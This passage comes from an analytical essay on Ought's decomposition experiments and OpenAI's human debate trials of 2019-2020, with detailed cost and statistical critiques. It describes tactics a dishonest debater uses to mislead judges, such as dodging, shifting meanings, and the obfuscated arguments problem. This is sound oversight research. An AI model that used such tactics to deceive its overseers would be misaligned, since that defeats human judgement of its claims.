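| Everything else | $165,618 | 14% |

If Ought booked participants' pay and all of Miller's fee under programme contractors, as the third row assumes, participants earned at most $161,824 in total. That ceiling is generous, because the sum also has to cover other developers and the people who managed the contractors. According to the filing, two contractors earned more than $100,000 each, but it names only Miller. If the other contractor's fee belongs in the same row, less than $62,000 remains for participants. At $25 an hour, the two ceilings would pay for about 6,500 and 2,500 hours. Even if participants received the full $161,824, their combined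 pay would be about the same as Miller's fee for web development.

Ought's donors were giving much larger sums. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists grants of $525,000 in May 2018, $1,000,000 over two years in November 2019, and $1,593,333 in January 2020. The last two made up most of the $3.8 million in donations that Ought (2020) announced that February. That total would have paid for participants for 19 years at $195,000 a year.

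Most of this money came too late for the experiments of 2019. ProPublica records that Ought began that financial year with net assets of $292,751, enough for about three months of that year's spending. Its revenue for the year was $4,745,714. If that includes the whole $3.8 million, other income was about $960,000, which together with the opening reserves was just enough to cover the year's spending. In the summer of 2019, Ought could therefore afford the participants it had but might have hesitated to hire twice as many. By the end of February 2020 it had about $3.7 million in cash and had already stopped the experiments. Its spending barely changed the following year, at $1,174,218. A lack of money may have kept the experiments small, but it doesn't easily explain why they ended.

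Whether money would have become an obstacle depends on the kind of trial. Telling 60% accuracy from guessing would take about 200 trials. At three levels per trial and an assumed 15 minutes per assignment, wages would come to about $52,000 with Most Interesting Branch, about $970,000 with full trees, and about $2.9 million with full trees and three people on every assignment. Ought could have paid for the Most Interesting Branch trials from its 2019 budget, but the $2.9 million version would have used up most of its new donations.

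Staff and software were harder to get than participants. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was meant to help Ought hire a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. In October 2019 Ought was still looking for someone to lead its engineering team, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral, which was more than it paid all its participants combined in a week. Mosaic suited factored generation but was a poor fit for the new experiments, so the engineers had begun to write a replacement that would let researchers set up different kinds of experiment without building a new application each time. In July 2018, Ought (2018) was already planning to delay extensive experiments until it had an application that could automatically reuse participants' earlier answers.

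Ought could have shortened the waiting by paying players to be online in shifts. A judge might then have picked up a sub-question within minutes. The full two-level tree whose judges ask one question at a time has 128 steps, which would take 32 hours at 15 minutes each. Keeping ten players on shift for those hours would cost $8,000, although the 171 assignments come to only about $1,100. To fill the idle time, the players would have to work on several trees at once, which requires a scheduler that tracks who has already seen what. Miller and another contractor, Andrew Schreiber, were working on this kind of scheduling, matching participants to waiting work.

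## OpenAI's human debates in 2019 and 2020: from crowd workers to a small trained group

A debate takes two debaters and a judge, so OpenAI could test its scheme with far fewer people than Ought needed for a question tree. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, the main researchers on a team called Reflection-Humans, ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. Barnes and Christiano continued in 2020 with a small group of practised debaters. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to counter most of them. They published two accounts of the work, but neither includes the number of debates or the share won by the honest side.

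### Crowd workers and two baselines

The first plan was a conventional experiment in which two debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters (about 60 words). Many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would then read the transcript and pick a winner. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe two baselines. The easier one was how often judges chose the right answer from the question alone, and the harder one was how often they did so after reading a single explanation for either the right or the wrong answer.

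The harder baseline is more informative because it isolates what the opposing debater adds. If judges do no better after a debate than after one explanation, the second debater's objections aren't helping them. But this comparison requires many judgements. If judges were right 60% of the time after one explanation and 75% after a debate, the team would have needed about 150 independent judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Crowd workers could supply that many cheaply, but ten workers who read the same transcript don't provide ten independent judgements, because they all depend on the same question and the same two debaters.

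The workers tried to finish each task as fast as possible, even when the team screened for able people, so a wrong verdict might have resulted more from haste than from debate itself. The team also suspected that judges needed to question the debaters, which they couldn't do with a finished transcript. There had been hints of this in the quantum-computing pilot in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

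The team therefore brought in better judges and let them talk to the debaters. Even when some very capable and motivated people spent about an hour on a debate, the results were unreliable. This failure is more worrying than the first because haste can't explain it, though Barnes and colleagues give no error rate.

The researchers attributed the failures to the debates themselves. When the honest side asked an awkward question, a dishonest debater could claim not to understand it, ask a question in return and go back to the most persuasive part of their own case. Judges lost track of which objections still stood. Sometimes the dishonest side got to choose how to break the problem down and chose a misleading way, so its later claims could all be true and still lead to the wrong answer.

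### More than 90% right in ten minutes

The team replaced the baselines with a target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Experimenters and participants should also feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, as it does in the theory, and a small gain over a baseline would not have shown that.

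OpenAI's researchers settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful understanding of concepts but little mathematics. They had also tried Ought's approach of using passages that only the debaters could read in full, but they preferred physics because its concepts are unfamiliar to the judge.

Good questions were scarce, and the team was left with a few favourites. One question about slinkies, the toy springs, failed because videos show how they behave but none of the debaters or experimenters could explain why. Several others looked fine until someone prepared the dishonest debater's argument and found that a second answer was also reasonable.

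The team did most of its testing internally, without outside pools of judges and debaters, and considered the target much quicker to measure than a comparison with baselines. This is true when the scheme is failing. If the dishonest side wins three of the first five debates, the team can stop, because judges who are right 90% of the time would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

Passing takes longer. To show accuracy above 90% at 95% confidence, the team would need a result that judges with exactly 90% accuracy would produce at most 5% of the time. With $n$ independent debates and at most $k$ errors, the condition is

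$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{n-i}\le 0.05.$$

With no errors the sum is just $0.9^n$, which first drops below 5% at 29 debates. One error raises the requirement to 46.

| Errors allowed | Debates needed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 95% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

A scheme that was right 95% of the time would meet the target but still fail the 29-debate test about three times in four. The test would need about 180 debates to give that scheme an 80% chance of passing. For a scheme that only just meets the target, testing against the target may not be quicker than running the original comparison.

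The small set of questions makes matters worse. Twenty-nine debates on three or four puzzles are not 29 independent trials, because a single puzzle with an easy refutation could account for a third of the honest debater's wins. Colleagues who have judged a puzzle also know too much to judge it again.

In February 2020 the team still described 90% as its target and did not claim to have reached it. It did not publish a count of its debates, so a reader can't tell whether it had held ten or several hundred. That January, by contrast, Ought (2020) published totals of 49 trees and 2,722 judgements for an experiment of its own.

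### Structured rounds

To stop debaters from dodging, the team gave up free text. Under the new rules, each debater writes an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters (about 45 words), at the same time as the other. Each then writes objections to the other's argument and decides which objections to their own to concede and which to challenge. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round, which should concern something small and specific.

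The rules did not specify who chooses the objection, so the team let the dishonest debater choose. This was a deliberately harsh test, because a dishonest debater will avoid the flaw whenever there is another option.

The new format shifts work from the judge to the debaters. A three-round debate has up to 16 steps for the two debaters, and each step is a short text or a decision about objections. The debaters also have to learn the rules and practise fitting a physics argument into 45 words.

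The short texts created a new problem in debates about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the total displacement rose, which it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could switch to the meaning that protected it. Explaining the switch to a judge took more text than the rules allowed.

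### Cross-examination and the people it requires

The team addressed this with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement, so the copy does not know how the debate continued. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air is included, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes and does not sink. If its answers change from one occasion to another, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

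With software, one can save a copy. Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes for people, both of which add labour:

- In good-faith backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may return to the round in question. The opponent commits to an answer, and the two replay the debate from there. One surprise about the opening round can double the work, and the team acknowledged that a game between uncooperative players could take exponentially long.
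- In team debate, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If one side suspects the other of changing its story, the suspect's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and wins the debate for their team by guessing correctly.

The team had not tried the second method by February 2020. A commenter on the write-up pointed out a flaw in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater who expects to lose should challenge. In *Debate update*, published that December, Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version in which the partner answers in the debater's place. This version rewards debaters for leaving clear notes about what they mean.

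Team debate takes five people instead of three, and the partners must not hear what happens after they leave. A partner who has read up to the third round can no longer answer questions about the first without knowing what came later. In the version for AI systems, a debater could put the same question to about ten copies and show the judge the most useful answer. Doing that with people would take ten partners who hadn't spoken to each other.

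Barnes and Christiano also introduced a question-definer, bringing the total to six people. This person says what the puzzle's wording means, without seeing the debate, so that the debaters don't argue about definitions.

Backtracking uses fewer people but requires opponents to cooperate. Ideally, each debater should know everything the other knows, as two copies of one AI system would, so they have to discuss their intentions in advance. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides. This is a sensible way to imitate matched debaters, but it removes the competition between two people who each want to win.

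### Outside judges return

By August 2020 the team was ready to have outsiders look for weaknesses in the debate rules. In a recruitment notice, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The team planned to start with a few volunteers and possibly add more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Honest debaters would earn $30 an hour and work at least five hours a week for at least two months, a minimum of about 40 hours and $1,200 per person.

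The judges again came from Mechanical Turk, now through a selection process, and had five minutes to judge the final round. The team had also used Positly, another online recruitment service, and got poor judgements from workers who were inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano report that they fixed this with a short test, in which judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

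Results with judges like these would apply to attentive laypeople rather than people in general, but that is a reasonable group to start with. Judging also took little time, since 46 debates at five minutes each need less than four hours. The team didn't publish how long the debaters spent, but if each debate took two debaters two hours, their wages at $30 an hour would total about $5,500, or $11,000 if each debater had a partner. OpenAI could easily have afforded a test whose results could be counted.

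### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Before reporting any such test, Barnes and Christiano described a strategy that none of their rules could stop, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater presents a long argument with a fatal error, and neither debater knows where the error is.

In one of their examples, a debater has to defend a false claim $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these two steps is wrong, but nobody can say which without knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater can split both steps again in a way that still leaves exactly one false statement in the whole set. After ten rounds there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ statements.

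The honest debater knows that $F$ is false but can only say that each statement has a small chance of being the bad one. A random path through the argument has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the bad statement. Otherwise the judge sees a true statement, which one debater calls certain and the other calls 99.9% likely.

A judge can't distrust every argument with this structure, because honest ones can look the same. If all 1,024 statements are true, a dishonest opponent can still insist that one is wrong but too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each had around 30 steps, with less than half of the argument expanded, and the debaters' largest disagreement at the end of any branch was roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, judges would often need to be at least 99% sure of a step. If an argument depends on 30 independent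 steps, 99% confidence in each gives 74% confidence in the whole, while 96% gives only 29%. A layperson with five minutes probably can't judge that finely.

The proof by Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an argument. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that real debaters might not. The human debates added evidence that this problem occurs in ordinary language and that a dishonest debater can often create it on purpose. Barnes and Christiano believed they could create it for every physics question they had been studying.

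An early sign of this came in 2019, in the debate where Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. As the honest debater, she was sure that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued for a difference using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where water flows faster. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A novice would have missed the problem, because noticing it requires knowing enough physics to trust the honest conclusion while being unable to fault the argument against it.

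The evidence is a set of worked examples by skilled players. Anyone can check the logic example, so it needs no sample. There is less support for the empirical claim that judges and experts can't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones in practice. In April 2021 Barnes told Filan, the interviewer on the podcast AXRP, that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can write such arguments. The team had written a number of them, looked them over and concluded that somebody who practised could become good at it. She thought she might find some of the mechanics arguments a bit fishy, but would have no such instinct in quantum physics. A reader of the December update asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically.

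The team could have run such a test by showing screened judges an honest argument and an obfuscated one and asking which to trust. Telling 60% accuracy from guessing would have taken about 200 independent judgements, or about 17 hours at five minutes each. Most of the work would have been writing enough different arguments, each with dozens of steps.

### Speed against countable results

Working internally let the team move quickly from a lost debate to a new rule. This was the right choice for finding faults in the rules, because one example is enough to show that a rule is broken. At one stage, the debater with the better answer won outright. If something was 98% likely and the dishonest debater called it 99.99% likely, the dishonest answer would look better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano didn't need judges to see that debaters trained to win would learn to exaggerate, and they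 switched to a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

Judging whether a change to the rules fixed a problem requires knowing how often it worked, and those counts are missing. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. But over the same period the debaters gained experience and the team changed its judges and questions, any of which could have produced the improvement. A colleague acting as judge may also know which rule is being tested, recognise a debater's style or remember an earlier debate on the same puzzle. Bias is especially likely in assessing whether dishonesty *feels* disadvantaged, as the team required, because the people judging how it felt had designed the rules.

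The team could have avoided some of this loss by keeping its fast internal loop and, every few months, trying the rules on a fixed set of fresh questions with outside judges who did not know which rules were new. A short table of wins and losses would have made the repairs much more convincing. But a high score would have meant little once Barnes and Christiano knew of a strategy that their debaters had not yet practised, so the case for a large confirmatory trial in late 2020 was weak.

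The small group was good at inventing attacks. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge from its much larger pool of contractors, but was disappointed. OpenAI's handful of participants took part in many debates, understood the physics and helped to think through the problems, and they found a strategy general enough to change the researchers' view of debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might be reliable only for arguments small enough, or robust enough, that random checks would expose a fatal flaw. They wanted a different method for decisions that rest on patterns a model has learned from data, and thought that machine learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way to study it than experiments with people. By April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate.

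## The argument-checking experiment of January 2020: what 49 trials could show

In January 2020, Ought published the number of finished trials in one of its paid experiments for the first time. William Saunders and five colleagues asked people to check short arguments about film reviews, and each person saw only one step of an argument at a time. Their write-up, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, reports 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. With the settings that worked best, the combined verdicts were right for 69% of the arguments.

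That is probably better than guessing. But 49 arguments are too few to show how much better, or whether splitting an argument into more steps helps, which matters most for decomposition. A sample large enough to settle this would have cost perhaps $30,000 to $70,000 in judges' pay, and Ought had the money. A larger sample would not have fixed some of the experiment's other faults.

### One judge for each step

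Each trial began with a random film review by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that the expert either believed or disbelieved with at least 90% confidence. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, and another expert looked for quotations that undermined the case. Ought called the result a claim tree and made three versions of each:

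- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, and each subclaim had its own quotations for and against.

One claim, simplified here, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a global audience despite China's ban on the film. Its four subclaims concerned the film's view of Chinese history, its criticism of communism, its politically charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. No judge read the review. Some judges saw the four subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all four were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was. This tree therefore had five steps, one for the main claim and one for each subclaim, while the average depth-2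 tree had 4.2.

Judges gave each step a probability between 0% and 100% and explained it in a sentence or two. At least four people judged each step. To combine their answers, Saunders and colleagues took a chosen percentile of the probabilities and compared it with a threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at a threshold of 50%. One failed step was enough to reject the whole claim. This rule suits an argument that needs every step, but it can be too strict when the four subclaims are separate reasons for the same conclusion, which may still hold if one of them fails.

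The experts finished the whole argument before anyone judged it, so judges could take the steps in any order and nobody had to wait for an answer to a sub-question, which had been the worst problem in 2019. However, judges could no longer ask follow-up questions, which had seemed to help in OpenAI's debates. Ought made 51 trees and collected enough judgements to analyse 49 of them.

### Results at each depth

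Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. So for each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that were accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
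| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |

The results for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought reported analysing only 49. Ought probably included the two incomplete trees by mistake. The error changes the accuracies very little but matters slightly when comparing depths.

Accuracy makes the method look more useful than it was. About half the claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Depth 2 came close to doing that. It accepted only 11 claims, rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, and got just nine more trees right than rejecting every claim would have.

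At depth 0, the baseline, judges saw only a claim and gave a median probability of 50% to true and false claims alike. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Guessing would score 20 or lower about 8% of the time. So judges couldn't tell from the wording which claims were true, and any success at the other depths had to come from the evidence.

### Why 2,722 judgements are 49 trials

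Judgements on the same tree are not independent, and neither are those of crowd workers who all read the same OpenAI debate. If a quotation makes a false subclaim look well supported, extra judges improve the estimate of how people respond to that quotation but provide no information about the next review.

Researchers who sample people in groups have the same problem. In a survey of medical practices, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains, measuring a second patient adds nothing if all the patients within a practice are identical. The usual correction is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

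$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

Suppose ten trees each receive five judgements, and each judgement is scored as right or wrong. If judgements on the same tree are unrelated, there are 50 independent observations. If the correlation $\rho$ between them is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, and the 50 judgements give about as much information as 17 independent ones. If everyone who sees a tree gives the same answer, they give as much as ten.

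At depth 2 each tree received about 32 judgements. With $\rho = 0.2$, near the top of the usual range in educational research, the design effect would be 7.2, and the 1,552 judgements would carry as much information as about 215 independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$ that number would fall to 94. The true $\rho$ may well be high, because everyone judging a tree was reacting to the same short argument. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found strong clustering in a reading test for language models that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

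These corrections apply to an analysis that scores individual judgements. Ought combined the judgements in each tree into one verdict and scored that verdict, so the sample size for its accuracy figures is 49.

Adding judges to the same trees soon helps very little. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting more answers to each question can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. By the same formula, going from 7.5 answers per question to 15 cuts the variance by about a tenth, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Ought averaged 7.5 judgements per step at depth 2, so it would have learned more from new trees than from more judges. It also spent 30% of all its judgements on depth 0, where judges had only the claim to go on.

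A verdict throws information away, since a step that scores 51% counts the same as one that scores 99%. An analysis of the probabilities themselves might have detected a smaller difference with the same data, but it would still have had to treat the reviews as a sample. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, show that when brain-imaging researchers don't treat their stimuli as a sample, their statistics apply only to the particular words or pictures in the study. Those statistics overstate the evidence most when many people respond to few items.

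### How much 49 trees could show

The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion $p$ from $n$ trials is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 34 correct verdicts out of 49, this gives 56% to 82%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 55% to 80%. Checking arguments step by step would hardly beat rejecting every claim at the lower end of these ranges, but would be a promising method with obvious room for improvement at the upper end.

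Depth 2 was right 14 percentage points more often than depth 0. If the two depths were independent samples, the difference divided by its standard error would be

$$z = \frac{0.694-0.549}{\sqrt{\frac{0.694\times0.306}{49}+\frac{0.549\times0.451}{51}}} \approx 1.5,$$

short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time.

But Ought used the same reviews at every depth, which allows a sharper test: a paired comparison, which counts only the trees on which the two depths gave different verdicts. The published totals give only a range for these counts. Without the two extra trees, depth 2 was right and depth 0 wrong on eight to ten trees, and the reverse was true on one to three. If the depths were equally accurate, a split at least that lopsided would occur between 2% and 9% of the time, depending on the exact counts. This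 is better evidence than the first calculation suggests, though still borderline.

Judges at depth 0 saw no evidence, so doing better than them shows only that quotations and subclaims help people judge a claim, which is unsurprising. The relevant test of decomposition compares depth 1, where one step carries the whole argument, with depth 2, where the work is split. Depth 2 did better by five points, with a $z$ of 0.5. Pairing the results by tree doesn't make this gap significant. Depth 2 got at most three more trees right than depth 1 did, and even if the two depths disagreed on only those three, chance alone would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time.

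Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't show whether the two depths differ. Depth 2 had a small advantage because judges of a main claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while judges at depth 1 saw 200 characters of supporting quotations, though some of the extra characters were uninformative standard wording. The experiment also had no group of judges who saw a complete depth-2 argument at once, so Ought could not measure how much splitting the argument reduced accuracy.

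### Settings chosen after seeing the data

The 69% depends on one pair of settings, the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. Ought also reported that with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy was 59% and precision was 60%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55% and the method accepted only a quarter of the true claims. Ought had picked a threshold in advance from earlier work but decided that the new set-up was too different for it to be useful.

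Choosing a threshold on the same data used to measure accuracy makes the accuracy look better than it is. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by drawing thousands of small simulated studies from the records of 44,503 people. Picking the best cutoff separately for each study overstated recall by an average of 4.9 percentage points in studies of 200 people and 2.2 points in studies of 500. Fixing the cutoff in advance removed nearly all of this bias. About a tenth of the people were depressed, so those studies contained roughly 20 and 50 cases. Ought had only 24 true claims, close to the smaller of those numbers, and tuned two settings instead of one. Its recall of 42% is therefore probably several points too high.

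The tuning is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the judges' answers had carried no information, the 11 claims accepted at depth 2 would have been a random draw from 24 true claims and 25 false ones. The chance of drawing at least ten true claims is about 1 in 565. Searching over many settings makes a lucky result more likely, but it would take about 29 independent tries to raise that chance to 5%, and neighbouring settings are not independent because they give almost the same verdicts. Rounder settings also show a difference between true and false claims. At the 25th percentile, nine trees with false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one tree with a true claim. So the judges probably picked up real flaws in some of the false arguments.

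The winning settings also changed what the experiment was testing. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest answer anyone gave, so the rule went from rejecting a claim if one step was weak to rejecting it if one judge was sceptical. If each of the 32 judgements on a sound argument had an independent 2.7% chance of falling below the threshold, only 42% of true claims would pass, which is the recall that Ought found.

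Under such a rule, the number of judges matters as much as the quality of the argument. At the same 2.7%, a tree with four judges per step would pass 63% of the time. Ought did not fix the number of judgements per step, so a true claim could fail just because more people had judged it.

### The price of an adequate sample

Comparing two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about

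$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trees in each condition. Separating 55% from 69%, roughly the gap between depths 0 and 2, takes 185. Separating 65% from 70%, roughly the gap between depths 1 and 2, takes about 1,370. The difference is about a third as large, and the required sample grows with the square.

Researchers now use the same kind of formula for AI systems. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes one and warns against counting repeated answers as independent. It also allows for pairing, which can shrink the sample. If verdicts on the same review at two depths have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of trees per condition, and both conditions can share the same reviews. The saving can be larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits a 2025 paper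 by Wang with showing that paired comparisons of language models can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones.

Ought did not publish how long a judgement took. If reading a step and explaining an answer takes three minutes, the 32 judgements on a depth-2 tree would cost $40 at the contractors' rate of $25 an hour. Judging 1,370 such trees would take about 2,170 hours and cost about $54,000. The table adds the cheaper condition and assumes the same number of judgements per tree as in Ought's experiment.

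| Study | Reviews | Judges' hours | Judges' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's experiment, all three depths | 49 | 136 | $3,400 |
| Depth 0 against 2 (55% and 69%), separate reviews | 370 | 449 | $11,200 |
| Depth 0 against 2, same reviews | 93 | 226 | $5,600 |
| Depth 1 against 2 (65% and 70%), separate reviews | 2,740 | 2,650 | $66,300 |
| Depth 1 against 2, same reviews | 690 | 1,335 | $33,400 |

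If judgements took six minutes, every figure for hours and pay would double. Even the most expensive study in the table would have cost well under a tenth of what Ought spent in a year. The paired version would have taken about nine weeks at the 150 hours a week that Ought's participants were working in October 2019.

Expert time is the larger obstacle. One expert has to read each review, write a claim, build the tree and find the quotations, and another has to rebut the claim. If the two experts together need an hour and a half per review, 690 reviews take about 1,000 hours and 2,740 take more than 4,000. Ought's employees, who cost more than $25 an hour, had written the claims and trees. Pairing is even more valuable than the table shows because it saves expert time, which is the scarcest labour.

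Ought never ran the larger study. It had ended its factored evaluation experiments before the results came out. Evans (2020) announced the results on a forum for alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The only reply came later from Wei Dai, a regular writer on the subject, who found the experiments not very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more.

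### Judges who had seen the tree before

The experiment was supposed to test people who knew only one step, but Ought had so few participants that many judged several steps of the same tree. Ought called this information contamination. A judge who has already seen weak quotations for a subclaim may find it hard to assume that the subclaim is true when judging the main claim.

This was hard to avoid because each tree took about 56 judgements across its three versions. Having a different person make each one would have required nearly everybody in the pool of 60, and the acknowledgements list only nine participants as having contributed many hours. Ought's scheduler kept people away from trees they had already seen where it could, but it also had to give participants steady work. No participant saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of the same tree. Ought also asked judges whether they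 were contaminated and discarded their answers if they said yes, but this check depended on people noticing what they remembered.

Contamination probably made the method look better, since a judge with more context is more likely to spot a false claim. The winning settings increased this bias because they let a single low answer reject a claim, so one judge who knew too much could produce a correct rejection that properly isolated judges would have missed.

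A small pool of judges causes another problem even if every judge remembers exactly what to ignore, because results that come mostly from nine people may reflect those people's habits. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, discuss experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. With too few people, the number of items needed for a sound conclusion can become infinite, so more film reviews would not have made up for a shortage of judges.

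More money could have fixed most of these problems. Ought had attracted more applicants than it could manage, and a hundred people working a few hours each cost no more in wages than ten people working ten times as long. The added expense would come from training and managing the larger group, and from screening out careless workers with a test like OpenAI's.

### Faults that a larger sample would keep

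Avoiding some of the remaining faults would have taken planning more than money. Ought could have decided on its settings and the number of judgements per step before collecting data. It also changed the judges' instructions slightly during the experiment in response to feedback, and a short pilot would have let it make those changes first. Saunders and colleagues listed all of these faults among their criticisms and hoped to preregister the next experiment.

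Ought also acknowledged problems with the claims. The same employee wrote both the claim and the argument for it, knew the experiment's purpose, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well, which may favour the method. An employee with little practice in deception may also have argued poorly for a false claim, which again raises the risk of a false pass. Ought could have paid one group to write claims and trained another to argue for them, though this would have taken some of the experts' time.

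The judges' disagreement is harder to deal with. Their answers to the same step varied widely, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. More judges would average out variation caused by carelessness. But Ought suspected that the variation came from an unclear task, in which case more judges would only measure the confusion more precisely.

Individual errors support that suspicion. Ought listed nine false claims that the method had accepted at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One of the eight was the claim about the banned film. The reviewer was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading, but none of the four subclaims was that he was glad about its *politics*. Rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, so the opposing expert could not point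 out the missing evidence.

In another tree, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on their maturity. Several passages in the review made clear that they were older, but these were scattered and the opposing expert's rebuttal had a 200-character limit. Letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, backed by quotations, would address both cases. It would also let them mislead judges more freely, so the rebuttals would need checking too.

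Twelve true claims failed at the same settings. For half of them, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree, as when a reviewer makes clear over two paragraphs that a film is good but no single sentence says so. Ought expected larger trees to help, but under its scoring rule one failed step is enough to fail a claim, and larger trees have more steps. With the average of 3.2 subclaims per claim, a tree of depth 5, the size Ought hoped to reach, would have about 155 steps. If steps fail independently, each sound step would have to pass 99.6% of the time for half of true claims to pass. The 42% recall at depth 2 implies that sound steps passed only about 81% of the time. A method for deeper trees would need a rule that tolerates some failed steps, or much more reliable judges.

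Some of the 21 errors may not have been mistakes by the method. Ought traced three accepted claims and five rejected ones partly to doubts about the claim itself, which might not have been clearly true or false. A study of 1,370 trees with the same share of doubtful claims would give a narrow confidence interval, but the estimated accuracy would partly reflect the experts' own errors. Having several people check each claim before anyone builds a tree would help. Ought also suggested switching to simpler material, such as arguments about arithmetic, where nobody can dispute the right answer. That would make failures much easier to interpret, but it would leave out the irony, implication and missing context that made the film reviews difficult to judge.

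## Human debate and critique studies from 2022: simpler tasks and larger samples

From 2022, researchers at New York University had people debate multiple-choice reading questions, and finished far more trials than Ought had. In their first two studies, written arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the third, with members of the university's debate team, judges who heard from two opposing experts were about ten percentage points more accurate than judges who heard from one. A Chinese group later asked people to criticise each other's answers, and then to criticise those criticisms. Accuracy rose at each step, partly because each step added labour. In all four studies the person making the final choice could see the whole exchange, so none tested whether people who each see a small part of a problem can solve it together.

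### One short argument for each answer

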